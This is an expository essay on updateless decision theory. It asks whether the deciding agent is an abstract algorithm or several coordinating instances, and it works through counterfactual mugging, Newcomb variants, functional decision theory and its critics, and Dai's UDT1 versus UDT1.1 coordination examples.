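# Whether an updateless decision-theory agent is one abstract policy or several coordinating agents

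## What an updateless agent chooses, and who does the choosing

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent picks the plan that looked best before it had observed anything, and sticks to that plan even when later observations show that it will lose the agent money. Wei Dai proposed UDT in August 2009 on the discussion forum LessWrong, where much of the argument about it has since taken place.

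People disagree about whether UDT gives good advice and about who takes that advice. A plan covers many situations, and different things may carry out its parts, such as a person today, the same person next week, a copy in another room, or a simulation on somebody else's computer. The agent could be whatever selects the plan, all the things that carry it out taken together, or each of them separately. In the last case there are several agents, and they need some reason to coordinate. The answer affects what it means for the agent to do well, and why anyone would go along with a plan that leaves them worse off.

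### Actions, policies and expected value

An action is something the agent can do when the moment of choice comes, and an observation is whatever the agent has learned by then. The agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before making any observation. To update is to revise those probabilities in the light of an observation. The expected value of an option is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of $10,000 has an expected value of $100. (Theorists usually average utilities, which measure how much the agent wants each result. Dollars will do here, on the assumption that the agent wants only money and values every dollar equally.)

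A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*). For example, "take the umbrella if the forecast is for rain, and otherwise leave it" is a policy, while "take the umbrella" is a single action. With two possible observations and two actions, there are four policies to compare.

Two older theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), compare actions in different ways. A CDT agent picks the action with the best effects and ignores anything the action could not bring about. An EDT agent picks the action it would be gladdest to learn it had taken, so it also counts what the action is evidence of. The two theories recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take only an opaque box, or take both that box and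 a transparent one that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Under EDT, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. Under CDT, the choice can't affect whether the million is there, so taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as a contest between efficacy and auspiciousness.

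For all that, followers of CDT and EDT share a habit. They first update on what they have observed, and then compare actions using the revised probabilities. The habit is easy to see in the formulas. Write E for expected value, U for the result in dollars, a for an action, o for the observation received and π for a policy. An agent following each theory picks the option that makes the matching quantity largest:

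- CDT: E[ U | do(a), o ]
- EDT: E[ U | a, o ]
- UDT: E[ U | π ]

The vertical bar means "given", and do(a) means that the agent imagines setting the action from outside, which removes the link between the action and its normal causes. The CDT and EDT lines follow *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023), and the UDT line follows the LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory*.

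The UDT line has no o in it. Choice that conditions on the observation is updateful, and choice that does not is updateless. An updateless agent still responds to what it sees, because π may assign different actions to different observations. It just doesn't use what it sees to decide which π is best. (Dai's first version, UDT1, picks the best action for the observation received, while UDT1.1, from 2010, picks the whole policy and then looks up the action. Where only one observation calls for a choice, the two agree.)

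Whether an agent updates is a separate question from whether it reasons causally or evidentially. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has supplied the million only if it expected the agent, on seeing it, to leave the $1,000 behind. An agent that sees the million and updates on it takes both boxes, under either CDT or EDT. An agent that doesn't update on seeing it takes only the box with the million, even if it keeps CDT's ordinary physical notion of cause.

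### Counterfactual mugging

The standard test case comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), which predates UDT by five months. It imagines a predictor called Omega that never lies and can work out what a person would do in situations that never arise. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the person for $100. On heads, it pays the person $10,000, but only if it works out that they would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega explains all this and asks for the money.

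Only one observation calls for a choice, so there are two policies: pay when asked, or refuse when asked. Refusing brings in nothing on either side of the coin. Judged from before the toss, or ex ante, paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

Once the person has seen tails and updated, heads has probability zero. The same payment is now worth −$100, against $0 for refusing.

Nesov ruled out the usual ways around the problem. The person had no warning, so they couldn't sign a contract with a penalty for refusing, and only their "ritual of cognition" determines whether Omega gets the $100. Omega will never come back, so the person has no reason to build a reputation with it. Nesov also stipulated that the coin is deterministic and lands tails in nearly every branch of a many-worlds universe, so the person can't take comfort in a richer counterpart somewhere else.

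A person who follows CDT or EDT keeps the money, but would have agreed to pay if asked early enough. *Updateless Decision Theory* explains how early. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent in detail and simulating it. A CDT agent will commit to paying before the scan, because the commitment then affects what the simulation does. After the scan it refuses to commit, even if it hasn't yet heard how the coin fell. An EDT agent will commit at any time until it learns the result, provided it regards its own choice as good evidence of what the simulation does. Either way, the agent wants one thing early and another later, which is called dynamic inconsistency. A UDT agent avoids this by using the ex ante sum at both times.

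An updateful agent can sometimes reach UDT's answer through different reasoning. If Omega predicts by running a simulation that sees just what the real person would see, then an agent who sees tails might be the simulation. At even odds, paying has a half chance of earning the real person $10,000 and a half chance of costing them $100, so the expected gain is again $4,950. This reasoning works only if the simulation cares about the real person's bank balance, which Nesov's set-up doesn't guarantee.

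Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, approached the case in programming terms. The post was partly a guess at a theory that Yudkowsky had discussed but not published, and according to the *Timeline of decision theory* it did not yet use the name UDT. Dai asked readers to imagine being "the decision algorithm of an AI". This algorithm is a program S that takes as input a string containing all the AI's memories and sensory information, and outputs a decision. The universe is a larger program that calls S as a subroutine, possibly in several places, and S should return whichever output makes the larger program run best.

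Dai wrote the mugging as a few lines of Python. (His code swaps heads and tails; this description follows Nesov's convention.) The AI begins with $100. On tails, its balance drops to zero if S returns "give $100". On heads, its balance rises to $10,100 if Omega's prediction function, applied to S, returns "give $100". With a perfect predictor, giving averages $5,050 and keeping averages $100, so the gap is again $4,950. S never sets the probability of heads to zero and recomputes. Giving can have the higher average even with an imperfect predictor. At these stakes, it does so as long as giving makes Omega more than one percentage point more likely to predict giving, because one per cent of $10,000 is the $100 at risk.

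The result depends on the prior. A commenter under Nesov's post invented No-mega, a predictor that pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If a person will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, the ex ante value of being a payer is $4,950 × (1 − p) and that of being a refuser is $10,000 × p, so paying is better only while p is below about 33%. Two updateless people facing the same Omega may therefore act differently without either being in error, because they started from different priors. In *Coherent Care*, Abram Demski (2026) defends UDT but considers this a real drawback, because a decision problem doesn't come with a prior and the agent has to supply one.

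### Five candidates for the agent

Nesov addressed a single "you" throughout. At least five things could answer to it.

- The algorithm, or the policy that it selects. This is Dai's chooser. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, a close relative of UDT, likewise treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. An algorithm has no wallet and sees no coin, but its output matters on both sides of the toss, and the figure of $4,950 fits it better than it fits anyone standing on one side.
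- The person before the toss. This person would sign up gladly. In Nesov's version, though, nobody tells this person about the deal, so the one human being whose expectations justify the policy never gets to choose it.
- The person who sees tails. This is the only candidate who parts with money, and does so knowing that none will come back.
- The person who would have seen heads. This person collects $10,000 without having to decide anything. Given that the coin fell tails, this person also never exists.
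- Omega's simulation, if Omega uses one. It faces the request for $100 in a world where the coin actually fell heads, and its answer settles whether the real person gets paid.

The simulation is the easiest of these to overlook, and several writers have treated it as important. AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, drew each problem as a game tree and argued that the predictor's step is equivalent to one more move by the same player, who has the same information at both points. Omega may not need to simulate a whole person. According to Nate Soares's *Notes on "Can you control the past?"*, accurate reasoning about someone's decision algorithm is enough to create an instance of it, meaning any concrete thing that runs the algorithm.

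Even people who know the mathematics well can disagree about what counts as "you". The LessWrong contributor cousin_it (2010) took the broadest possible view in *Another attempt to explain UDT*, writing "You're all your copies at once." *You're not one you* takes a much narrower view, treating the person before the coin toss, the person after heads and the person after tails as distinct agents who may want different things.

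The question "one agent or several?" is hard to answer partly because it combines three questions, and answering any one of them does not settle the other two.

AlephNeil took UDT to be a theory for a single player, with everyone else in the game counting as machinery. A commenter under *You're not one you* similarly argued that an updateless agent makes only one decision, its choice of policy, and that all its actions follow from that. But a single decision is weak evidence of a single agent, since a committee of several people can also make one.

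The choice is worth $4,950 from one standpoint and −$100 from another. Both calculations are correct, which leaves open which standpoint should be used to judge the choice. Defenders of CDT have long relied on this distinction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they can grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box in Newcomb's problem and still hold that actually taking one box is irrational. Some go further and conclude that UDT doesn't really conflict with CDT and EDT, because UDT is a theory of good policies while the other two are theories of good actions. Demski rejects this conclusion, arguing that an agent is centrally a collection of related decisions with a shared purpose, so advice that sets those decisions against one another must be mistaken in some way.

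Suppose everyone agrees that paying is the best policy and agrees on the standpoint that makes it so. We can still ask why the acting agent would follow that policy. The person looking at tails still has the $100, is bound by no contract, and will have no further dealings with Omega. If the agent is the algorithm, there may be little left to explain, since the person pays because that is what the algorithm outputs. If the person on tails is an agent in their own right, paying looks more like a gift to someone who will never exist, and they need a reason to pay that they can accept after seeing the coin.

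## The abstract algorithm and the people or machines that run it

Dai's program S suggests one answer, which is that the agent is the algorithm, and people, copies and simulations are places where it acts. Eliezer Yudkowsky had been developing similar ideas, and after Dai's post he summarized his in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). Its one-sentence version begins "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement", and goes on to include every other instance or simulation of that computation.

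### One computation in several places

Yudkowsky's argument starts with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that are both multiplying 123 by 456. An observer knows the exact physical state in which each calculator started, but doesn't know the product. If the observer sees 56,088 come up on Mars, they will conclude that Venus shows 56,088 too, because they have now learned the product. In a causal graph (a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects), however, two things that don't affect each other can be correlated only through their causes. The observer already knew those causes, so by this rule they should learn nothing about one calculator from the other.

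This is logical uncertainty, and Yudkowsky proposed giving it its own node in the graph. The node stands for the true product, and arrows run from it to both displays. It behaves much like an ordinary unknown cause. If two of three calculators showed 56,088 and the third showed 56,086, we would treat each display as evidence about the product and suspect a fault in the third.

A decision is also the result of a calculation, so it can have a node too. A CDT agent asks what would follow if its own physical action were different. Under timeless decision theory (TDT), the agent asks what would follow if the result of the calculation were different, and every instance changes along with it. In symbols, the agent picks the action A that makes this sum over outcomes O largest:

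Σ U(O) × P( this computation yields A □→ O | rest of the universe )

Here U(O) is the value of an outcome, and the arrow □→ means "if the first thing were true, the second would be true". "This computation" refers to the formula itself. Yudkowsky's longer paper, *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), likewise represents the decision-maker as a computational process.

Yudkowsky and Soares used the idea in functional decision theory (FDT), whose followers ask, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" Their first example is a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, who sit in separate rooms and know that they reason alike. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and her twin gets nothing. A CDT agent sees that defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does, so both twins defect. An FDT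 agent sees that her twin is going through the same reasoning and will reach the same decision, so she cooperates.

Philosophers distinguish a type, such as the letter e, from its tokens, the particular e's on a page. A CDT agent imagines changing only the token action, while an FDT agent imagines changing the type, along with everything that "subjunctively depends" on its decision function. Two calculators adding 6,288 and 1,048 both depend in this way on the same sum, even if humans built one and aliens the other. Merely being the same colour would not connect them in this way.

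A single function determines both twins' choices, but each twin receives her own payoff, and the cooperating twin's stated reason is that *she* will be better off. Because the payoffs are symmetrical, it makes no difference here whose money counts in the reasoning, though it might in other cases. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't claim that the function is a real thing. They explain in a footnote that they speak of a logical object only to simplify the exposition, and that they remain agnostic about what computations are. Someone could therefore follow FDT's advice without believing that the agent is literally abstract.

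### The person and the decision procedure

Soares went further in his notes to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had written about two copies of a deterministic program that receive identical inputs. Whatever one copy writes on its whiteboard, the other writes too, perhaps light-years away, and Carlsmith found this sort of control at a distance extremely weird. Soares thought the weirdness came from taking "you" to mean one particular body. "You are the pattern, not the meat," he wrote, arguing that if two bodies run the same mind and have seen the same things, there is no further fact about which of them is you.

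Whole minds rarely have exact copies, though. According to Soares, people do share with others a small part of the mind that handles simple choices. He illustrated this with Omicron, a much weaker predictor than Omega. Omicron can't predict what somebody would draw on a whiteboard, which might depend on their mood or the feel of the wind, but can easily predict whether they will take one box in Newcomb's problem. Omicron's reasoning therefore contains an instance of the person's decision procedure but not of the whole person.

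For this reason Soares denied that he personally controls the past. His decision procedure controls the future of each of its instances, and some of those instances come before him. Omicron works out the choice, then she fills the box, and then the person opens it, so nothing has to run backwards in time. The procedure controls nothing that happened before its first instance. Soares compared the full person to a longer calculation. Suppose you check with a calculator whether 7 divides 1,331, then bet on the answer. Later, somebody else tests whether 1,331 is prime and divides it by 7 along the way. It would be odd to say that the primality test caused your bet.

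Soares applied the same distinction to himself and Carlsmith. In a stag hunt, two hunters do best if both go after the stag, but each can catch a hare alone. Soares and Carlsmith would each recognise the game, do the same short calculation and reach the same conclusion. The calculation would determine both choices, though neither man would control the other. If they had to draw matching pictures, they would probably fail, because drawing depends on many things they don't have in common.

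Carlsmith asked whether a person doesn't at least control what their own algorithm outputs. Soares replied that the algorithm controls what *he* outputs, not the other way round. He made an exception for people still wavering over Newcomb's problem. They bring their personality and half-remembered arguments to the choice, so for them "the person" and "the algorithm" mean nearly the same thing. On his account, then, the size of the agent depends on how much of the person goes into the decision. Carlsmith suspected that they would soon be arguing about terminology. Soares was content to say that his claims hold for one sense of "you", and then to defend that sense as the right one.

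*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) rejects the suggestion that a person facing the boxes might be the predictor's simulation, on the grounds that the person is conscious and we can stipulate that the simulation isn't. This objection weakens the argument that someone who sees tails might be a simulation acting on a real person's behalf. It does much less damage to Soares's view, because the decision procedure has an instance in Omicron's rough model of a choice even though nobody supposes that model is conscious.

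Counterfactual mugging is a harder case for the view. Omicron's reasoning actually took place before the person reached the boxes, but in the mugging we can credit the procedure with the $10,000 only if we count an instance in a world that the person paying knows is not the actual one. One LessWrong critic makes a similar complaint about the whole approach, arguing that it is a substantive claim that you are an algorithm and not just your concrete instance, and that cooperation between twins doesn't support this claim because an EDT agent who thinks of itself as a lump of matter also cooperates.

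Dai defends the algorithm view by arguing that it makes consequences easier to define. If an AI knows its own source code S, the consequences of its doing X could be defined as whatever follows logically from "S outputs X". No agent could know its own physical details precisely enough to define consequences from them in the same way. But humans don't know their own source code, and Dai admits this makes him somewhat suspicious of the approach.

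### Which algorithm does a thing run?

All of this assumes there is a fact about which algorithm a physical thing is running. The philosopher William MacAskill denied this in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He imagined a foreign calculator identical to ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same thing there as here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, which is a different algorithm. If a minus sign there marks a positive number, the two calculators run the same algorithm in different notation. In MacAskill's view, no further fact settles which algorithm the foreign calculator runs, because there are only two physical processes and people choose how to read them. The same would apply to a person and a predictor's simulation of that person, so FDT would recommend taking one box on one reading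 and two boxes on another.

A general theory of computation might determine which algorithm an object runs, but MacAskill expects it to assign each object too many, because most such theories match physical states to computational ones and there are many ways to do the matching. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision procedure, and an FDT agent choosing between boxes would then have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice.

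A LessWrong commenter also raised this problem, questioning Dai's habit of writing S in several places in the same world program. The commenter wrote Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes as two programs. One calls S both where the agent chooses and where Omega predicts. The other calls S where the agent chooses, but has Omega predict a separate fixed program, S1, which in fact gives the same answers. The two programs produce the same payout whatever S actually does. They differ in what the payout *would* have been if S had done something else, so the first favours taking one box and the second favours taking both. Instances may differ in hardware and even in code, so there is "quite a bit of latitude" about which computations count as logically equivalent. If so, writing S twice may assume what UDT1 was supposed to work out.

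Dai replied that S stands for a specific piece of code, which has access to its own text and must compute which parts of the world depend on it. Elsewhere he conceded that he didn't know how to solve some problems with the method for doing this. Yudkowsky's summary also lists, among the gaps in TDT, computations that are only uncertainly correlated with one another.

Many predictors don't run anything like the agent's algorithm. MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and that the predictor goes by nationality. With $1,000 and $1 million at stake, EDT favours one box even if the predictor is right only 51% of the time, because the expected payoff is $510,000 for one box and $491,000 for two. An FDT agent would apparently treat the link as a statistical pattern and take both. Abram Demski suggested that defenders of FDT could accept this. MacAskill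 answered that the theory would then lose much of its appeal, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. He also imagined gradually making a simple physical process more like a predictor. At some step, a tiny change would turn it into an instance of the agent's algorithm, and FDT's advice would switch from two boxes to one.

The sharp flip is the weakest of these objections. Demski pointed out that any theory of expected value has such thresholds, since a tiny change can decide which of two nearly equal options comes out ahead. He also thinks we need facts about computation for other purposes, such as telling whether an organism is suffering, if suffering depends on what a brain computes. But he agreed that the surplus of algorithms is a serious obstacle that a successful theory would have to remove.

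Yudkowsky had an answer to MacAskill's minus-sign example ten years before MacAskill raised it. In *What Program Are You?* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson asked how an agent can know which computation it implements. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that several descriptions can be valid at once. When a calculator shows 6 for 3 + 3, we learn both what 3 + 3 is and that the sum is even, and if our reasoning is sound, neither description will lead us to contradict ourselves about other calculators. The same applies to MacAskill's two machines. Anyone who knows how the foreign machine works can see 7,336 on ours and infer −7,336 on theirs, whether or not they call it the same algorithm. Accidental matches are harder to dismiss this way, because if part of the economy really did mirror the agent's procedure, we could draw the same kind of inference about it.

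Dai wasn't satisfied, because when two players in a prisoner's dilemma run similar but not identical programs, each needs to know how far the other's choice varies with its own, and they can't work this out from the number of valid descriptions. Yudkowsky replied that this is a gap in our general understanding of logical reasoning, which TDT fills with what he called a "magic module". He also raised another difficulty. If you *observe* a mechanism like yours choosing A2 over A1, you can infer that A2 was worth more. But you shouldn't infer this when you merely *suppose*, while deliberating, that you choose A2, because then any option you consider will look like the best one.

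Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and published his objections as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). One objection is that if a function in fact outputs "one box", supposing that it outputs "two boxes" means supposing a mathematical falsehood, from which any conclusion follows. The opaque box would be empty, and would also contain a million dollars and a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the lack of a good theory of such suppositions is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, finds a similar admission in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020). Their defence is that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from an open conjecture, even though it may turn out to be impossible. An agent that is still deliberating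 is in much the same position, since it doesn't yet know which of its outputs is impossible. This defence makes the task look feasible, but it doesn't specify which facts the agent should hold fixed while it imagines a different output.

Schwarz's other objection bears more directly on who the agent is. He imagines someone deciding whether to have children who knows that children would make their life miserable. This person's father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the person might never have been born, and they would rather exist miserably than not exist. So FDT tells them to have children. A CDT agent in the same position stays childless and has a much better life. The father and the child share an algorithm, but the father has already chosen, and treating the two choices as one makes the child's life worse.

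Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". This is an ordinary possibility that doesn't require supposing anything mathematically false. It would also make the agent an individual with a disposition, so the father's choice would no longer change automatically with the child's.

### When two instances count as one agent

In *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*, John Wentworth tries to reach something like FDT's conclusion without asking what anyone ought to do. Calling a running program an agent is a summary that leaves out the loops and arithmetic and keeps only the claim that the program's output maximises some objective, given its input. Wentworth asks when such a summary is valid. In general, the details it leaves out should be independent of one another, given what it keeps. For example, an astronomer can treat distant stars as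 points with a mass and a position because, once those are known, the motion inside one star gives almost no information about the motion inside another.

Suppose two instances run from the same source code. If we draw a box around one instance and call it the agent, the details we leave out of our summary still carry information about the other instance, because both have the same internal structure. If we draw the box around both instances and their source code, the omitted details no longer carry information about anything outside it. The pair must also maximise something to count as an agent, so two copies of an arbitrary script wouldn't qualify. Wentworth adds that an agent might sometimes have a reason to randomise, because this could make the instances independent enough for separate boxes to work.

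This would turn "one agent or several?" into a question about the structure of the system, with no need for a Platonic object. Wentworth acknowledges two problems with it. The first, which he calls "kind of embarrassing", is that the outcome depends only on what the two instances *do*, so it isn't clear why anyone choosing an action should care that their inner workings are correlated. He suspects that the answer involves the agent's ignorance of its own behaviour, which would bring back the logical uncertainty he had hoped to postpone. The second is convergent evolution, in which two instances might compute the same function without any shared history or structure, like the human and alien calculators. FDT groups such instances together, but Wentworth's test gives no reason to. He defers to Demski's view that a decision theory should account for behaviour that is correlated for a reason,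 and need not cover every coincidence.

### What the algorithm already knows

Even with a perfect test for shared algorithms, someone would have to decide where the algorithm ends and its input begins. A commenter on Hanson's post described the two extremes. If your program is the laws of physics, you should choose as though you controlled every physical object. If every distinct physical state is a different program, you control only the exact state you are in. Dai proposed that decision theory should take the split between program and data as given, much as it takes a prior. This is workable for software, because the designer has already made the split, but it is less helpful to a person wondering which parts of their character are program and which are data.

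Objecting to Soares's notes, Vladimir Nesov argued that the phrase "my decision algorithm" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify what the algorithm already knows and what its policy takes as input. In his own counterfactual mugging, two descriptions of the algorithm fit the same person, and whether that person should pay the $100 depends on which is used. If the result of the coin toss is an input, the algorithm has instances in both the heads and tails cases, and paying is the better policy. If the algorithm already contains the fact that the coin fell tails, all its instances are in the tails case, and paying only loses money.

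Nesov would choose an intermediate level, where the algorithm contains little enough information that everyone who needs to coordinate can share it, but enough to reach a decision with the time and memory its instances have. The right level varies between groups, so he would limit each group's algorithm to its members' common knowledge about one another. He calls the resulting decision-maker an adjudicator, and it is distinct from any member's private algorithm.

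## Choosing one action or choosing the whole policy

People can agree about what an algorithm already knows and what counts as its input but still disagree about how it should choose. Dai's UDT1 picks a single action and his UDT1.1 picks a whole policy, though the two usually give the same answer. Dai replaced UDT1 with UDT1.1 in February 2010 because he found a game in which two copies of a UDT1 agent fail to coordinate even though they have the same goals.

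### How the two procedures compute

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out both procedures formally. Both kinds of agent start with a list of programs that might describe their world. An execution history E is a complete record of one way those programs could run, and the agent's utility function U scores each history. A subroutine M, which Dai called a mathematical intuition, estimates how likely each history would be if the agent made a given choice. X stands for an input and Y for an output.

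A UDT1 agent works as follows:

1. Receive the input X.
2. For each possible output Y, compute Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E), adding up over all histories E.
3. Return the output with the highest total.

A UDT1.1 agent does most of its work before it looks at the input:

1. List every available policy f.
2. For each f, compute Σ M(f, E) × U(E), again adding up over all histories.
3. Keep the policy with the highest total, f*.
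4. Look at the input X and return f*(X).

Both agents are updateless because neither revises its probabilities on receiving X. UDT1 uses X only to work out where in the world its output will take effect. UDT1.1 leaves X out of the sum, so an agent that remembers f* never has to repeat the calculation. Since an input includes the agent's memories, a policy can cover a long series of events and give a different action at each stage.

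Dai's original post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, already contained both ideas. In one example, an AI predicts draws without replacement from an urn of five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw it states the probability of red, and its average score is highest when those probabilities are right. The best prediction is the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is also what an agent that updates would say. Dai suggested that the AI could approximate this by trying random policies, or functions from histories to predictions, to find the one with the best average score. But in the post's general procedure, the AI chose one output at a time, and Dai later explained that he had assumed the best policy would emerge from the best individual choices. It does in the urn example, because each prediction affects only its own term in the total score.

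### Two copies that must choose differently

In Dai's counterexample, one copy of an agent receives the number 1 and another copy receives the number 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating. If they choose different letters, each copy gets $10, and otherwise neither gets anything. Both copies care about the combined winnings. There are four policies:

| Policy | Copy told 1 | Copy told 2 | Combined winnings |
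|---|---|---|---|
| AA | A | A | $0 |
| AB | A | B | $20 |
| BA | B | A | $20 |
| BB | B | B | $0 |

AB and BA are both globally optimal. Suppose the copy told 1 runs UDT1. It imagines choosing A and tries to work out the outcome, which depends on the other copy's choice. It could infer that the other copy would also choose A if both had received the same number, but it can't because their numbers differ.

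This copy would prefer A only if it thought that choosing A goes with the other copy choosing B, and did not also think that choosing B goes with the other copy choosing A. Dai could find nothing in UDT1 that would treat the two cases differently, so A and B come out equal. If the copy breaks the tie alphabetically, it chooses A. The copy told 2 has the same tie and the same rule, so it also chooses A, and they win nothing. They would do better if each tossed a coin, because their letters would differ half the time, but they would still win an average of only $10 between them.

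UDT1.1 also runs into a tie, between the policies AB and BA, and alphabetical order picks AB. Both copies work this out before they look at their numbers, so both arrive at AB. The copy that sees 1 then chooses A, and the copy that sees 2 chooses B. Alphabetical order failed as a tie-breaker for single letters, but it works here because each option specifies what both copies do.

One commenter objected that the copy told 1 has already seen the 1, so it can choose only what to do on seeing 1 and has no control over the other copy. McAllister replied that the agent has received the number but hasn't looked at it yet, as if it had stored the number until it had chosen a policy. They agreed that "input" has to mean whatever the agent hasn't yet processed, and that everything else it knows is part of its code. This is close to Nesov's point about what the algorithm already knows. Once one copy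 has the 1 built into its code and the other has the 2, they no longer run quite the same algorithm, and neither can assume that the other will reach the same policy.

The copies also need to break ties in the same way. If the copy told 2 used reverse alphabetical order, it would settle on BA and choose A. The copy told 1 would settle on AB and also choose A, so they would again win nothing. Dai called his fix straightforward only for agents that already share their source code and preferences. He also described a harder game in which the copies have different preferences. They still get nothing if they make the same choice, but one way of choosing differently gives them 4 and 5, and the other gives them 5 and 4. Each copy prefers a different one, and Dai could see no principled way for them to settle on either.

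### More than breaking ties

An example in *Updateless Decision Theory* suggests that UDT1.1 is more than a better way of breaking ties. Someone flips a coin, shows it to an agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. The best policy is to take $20 whichever way the coin lands, and UDT1.1 always does this.

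UDT1 may take the $10, depending on its prior. Suppose it thinks its counterpart will take the $20 with probability q, regardless of its own choice. Then choosing $20 is worth $20 × q and choosing $10 is worth $10 × (1 − q), so it prefers the $10 whenever q is below one third. If its counterpart's q is also below one third, both take the $10, as each thought likely. "Always take $10" is a locally optimal policy, since changing the choice on just one side of the coin would reduce the payment to zero.

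This example depends on the agent's mathematical intuition about the counterpart, which UDT1 doesn't specify. The LessWrong contributor cousin_it avoided the problem by considering agents that act only on what they can prove. Such a UDT1 agent looks for proofs of the form "if all my instances that receive this observation take this action, the utility will be U". A UDT1.1 agent looks for proofs about what happens if all its instances, whatever they observe, follow a given policy. Two games with buttons show the difference.

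In the matching game, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with buttons numbered 1 and 2. Each wins $100 if both press 1, $200 if both press 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. Both players have the same information, so a UDT1 player can prove that if every instance in its position presses 2, each wins $200. Neither player could improve on either matching outcome by switching alone, but UDT1 reaches the better one without considering policies.

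In the obedience game, an experimenter tells each of two players which button to press, and their instructions may differ. Each player wins $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. A UDT1 player told to press 1 tries to prove what happens if everyone told to press 1 does so. It can't, because the other player may have been told to press 2, and the supposition doesn't specify what a player with that instruction does. A UDT1.1 player considers the policy of pressing whichever button the experimenter names, and can prove that this is worth $500. Every other policy is worse. "Always press 1", for example, pays $500, $100 or nothing, depending on the instructions. UDT1 therefore fails in this game even though no two policies tie for best.

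The failure is peculiar because obeying is better whatever the other player does. It gains $400 if the other player obeys and $100 if they don't. A CDT player treats the other's choice as fixed, so it would obey. UDT1 doesn't treat its other instances' choices as fixed, which allowed it to find the $200 in the matching game. In the obedience game, the same approach leaves it unable to prove that obeying is better, though this is obvious to the much simpler CDT player.

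The contributor arguing with cousin_it saw no reason to disobey, unless a player thought that its obeying made the other less likely to obey. The contributor also doubted that UDT1 was reliable in the matching game, where its success seemed to depend on favourable assumptions about how the two choices are correlated. cousin_it accepted that the difference between the theories might be less clear for agents that use probabilities, and thought the only way to find out was to formalise the mathematical intuition. So the obedience game is good evidence about agents that rely on proofs, but not about every UDT1 agent. Removing the tie from Dai's game doesn't help agents that rely on proofs either. Even if both copies preferred AB to BA, the copy told 1 couldn't prove that choosing A was worth any particular amount.

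### Choosing an intuition that wins

McAllister argued that UDT1 could win Dai's game after all. UDT1 allows any mathematical intuition, so it is enough to find one that works, and McAllister gave an example:

| Copy | If it chooses | It predicts the outcome | Combined winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told 1 | A | AB | $20 |
| Told 1 | B | BB | $0 |
| Told 2 | A | AA | $0 |
| Told 2 | B | AB | $20 |

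With these predictions, the copy told 1 chooses A, the copy told 2 chooses B, and they win. The predictions are also sensible. The copy told 2 will choose B, so the copy told 1 is right to think they would lose if it also chose B.

Nesov called this cheating because McAllister had decided which strategy should win and then written an intuition that already contained that strategy. The same trick could produce a UDT1 agent that makes the right choice in any problem, or one that always makes the worst choice.

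McAllister then proposed three general conditions meant to pick out a winning intuition without assuming the answer. The intuition must predict with certainty which history would follow from each choice. The agent must get the utility it expects. And if someone changed one of the program's outputs and nothing else, the result must match what the intuition predicted for that output. McAllister checked every case and found that all intuitions meeting these conditions lead to AB or BA. AA, for instance, is impossible because each copy would correctly predict that switching to B by itself would bring in $20, and so wouldn't choose A.

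These conditions rule out any policy that could be improved by changing a single choice, but they allow locally optimal policies that are worse than the best one. In Dai's game, every locally optimal policy happens to be globally optimal. But in the choice between $10 and $20, an agent that takes $10 on both sides of the coin can meet all three conditions, because it correctly predicts that changing one choice alone would leave it with nothing. McAllister wasn't optimistic that the conditions would be enough in general.

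Nesov wasn't satisfied even in Dai's game, because two intuitions remain possible and nothing in the problem favours either. He argued that if an agent can't infer which outcome will happen, its intuition should be uncertain. But he thought Dai had assumed too quickly that the intuition would treat the two outcomes symmetrically. Only one of them will happen, and a general method for reasoning about mathematics might lean slightly towards it, perhaps enough to settle the matter. He thought we would have to discover what such a method is like, though, and that a designer couldn't just pick its conclusions for each game.

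McAllister answered that a designer could choose between the two intuitions alphabetically. This would produce agents that win, but the designer would then be choosing a plan for both copies and building it into each, which is the job UDT1.1 gives to the agent. The copies would look like separate deciders only because the designer had already coordinated them.

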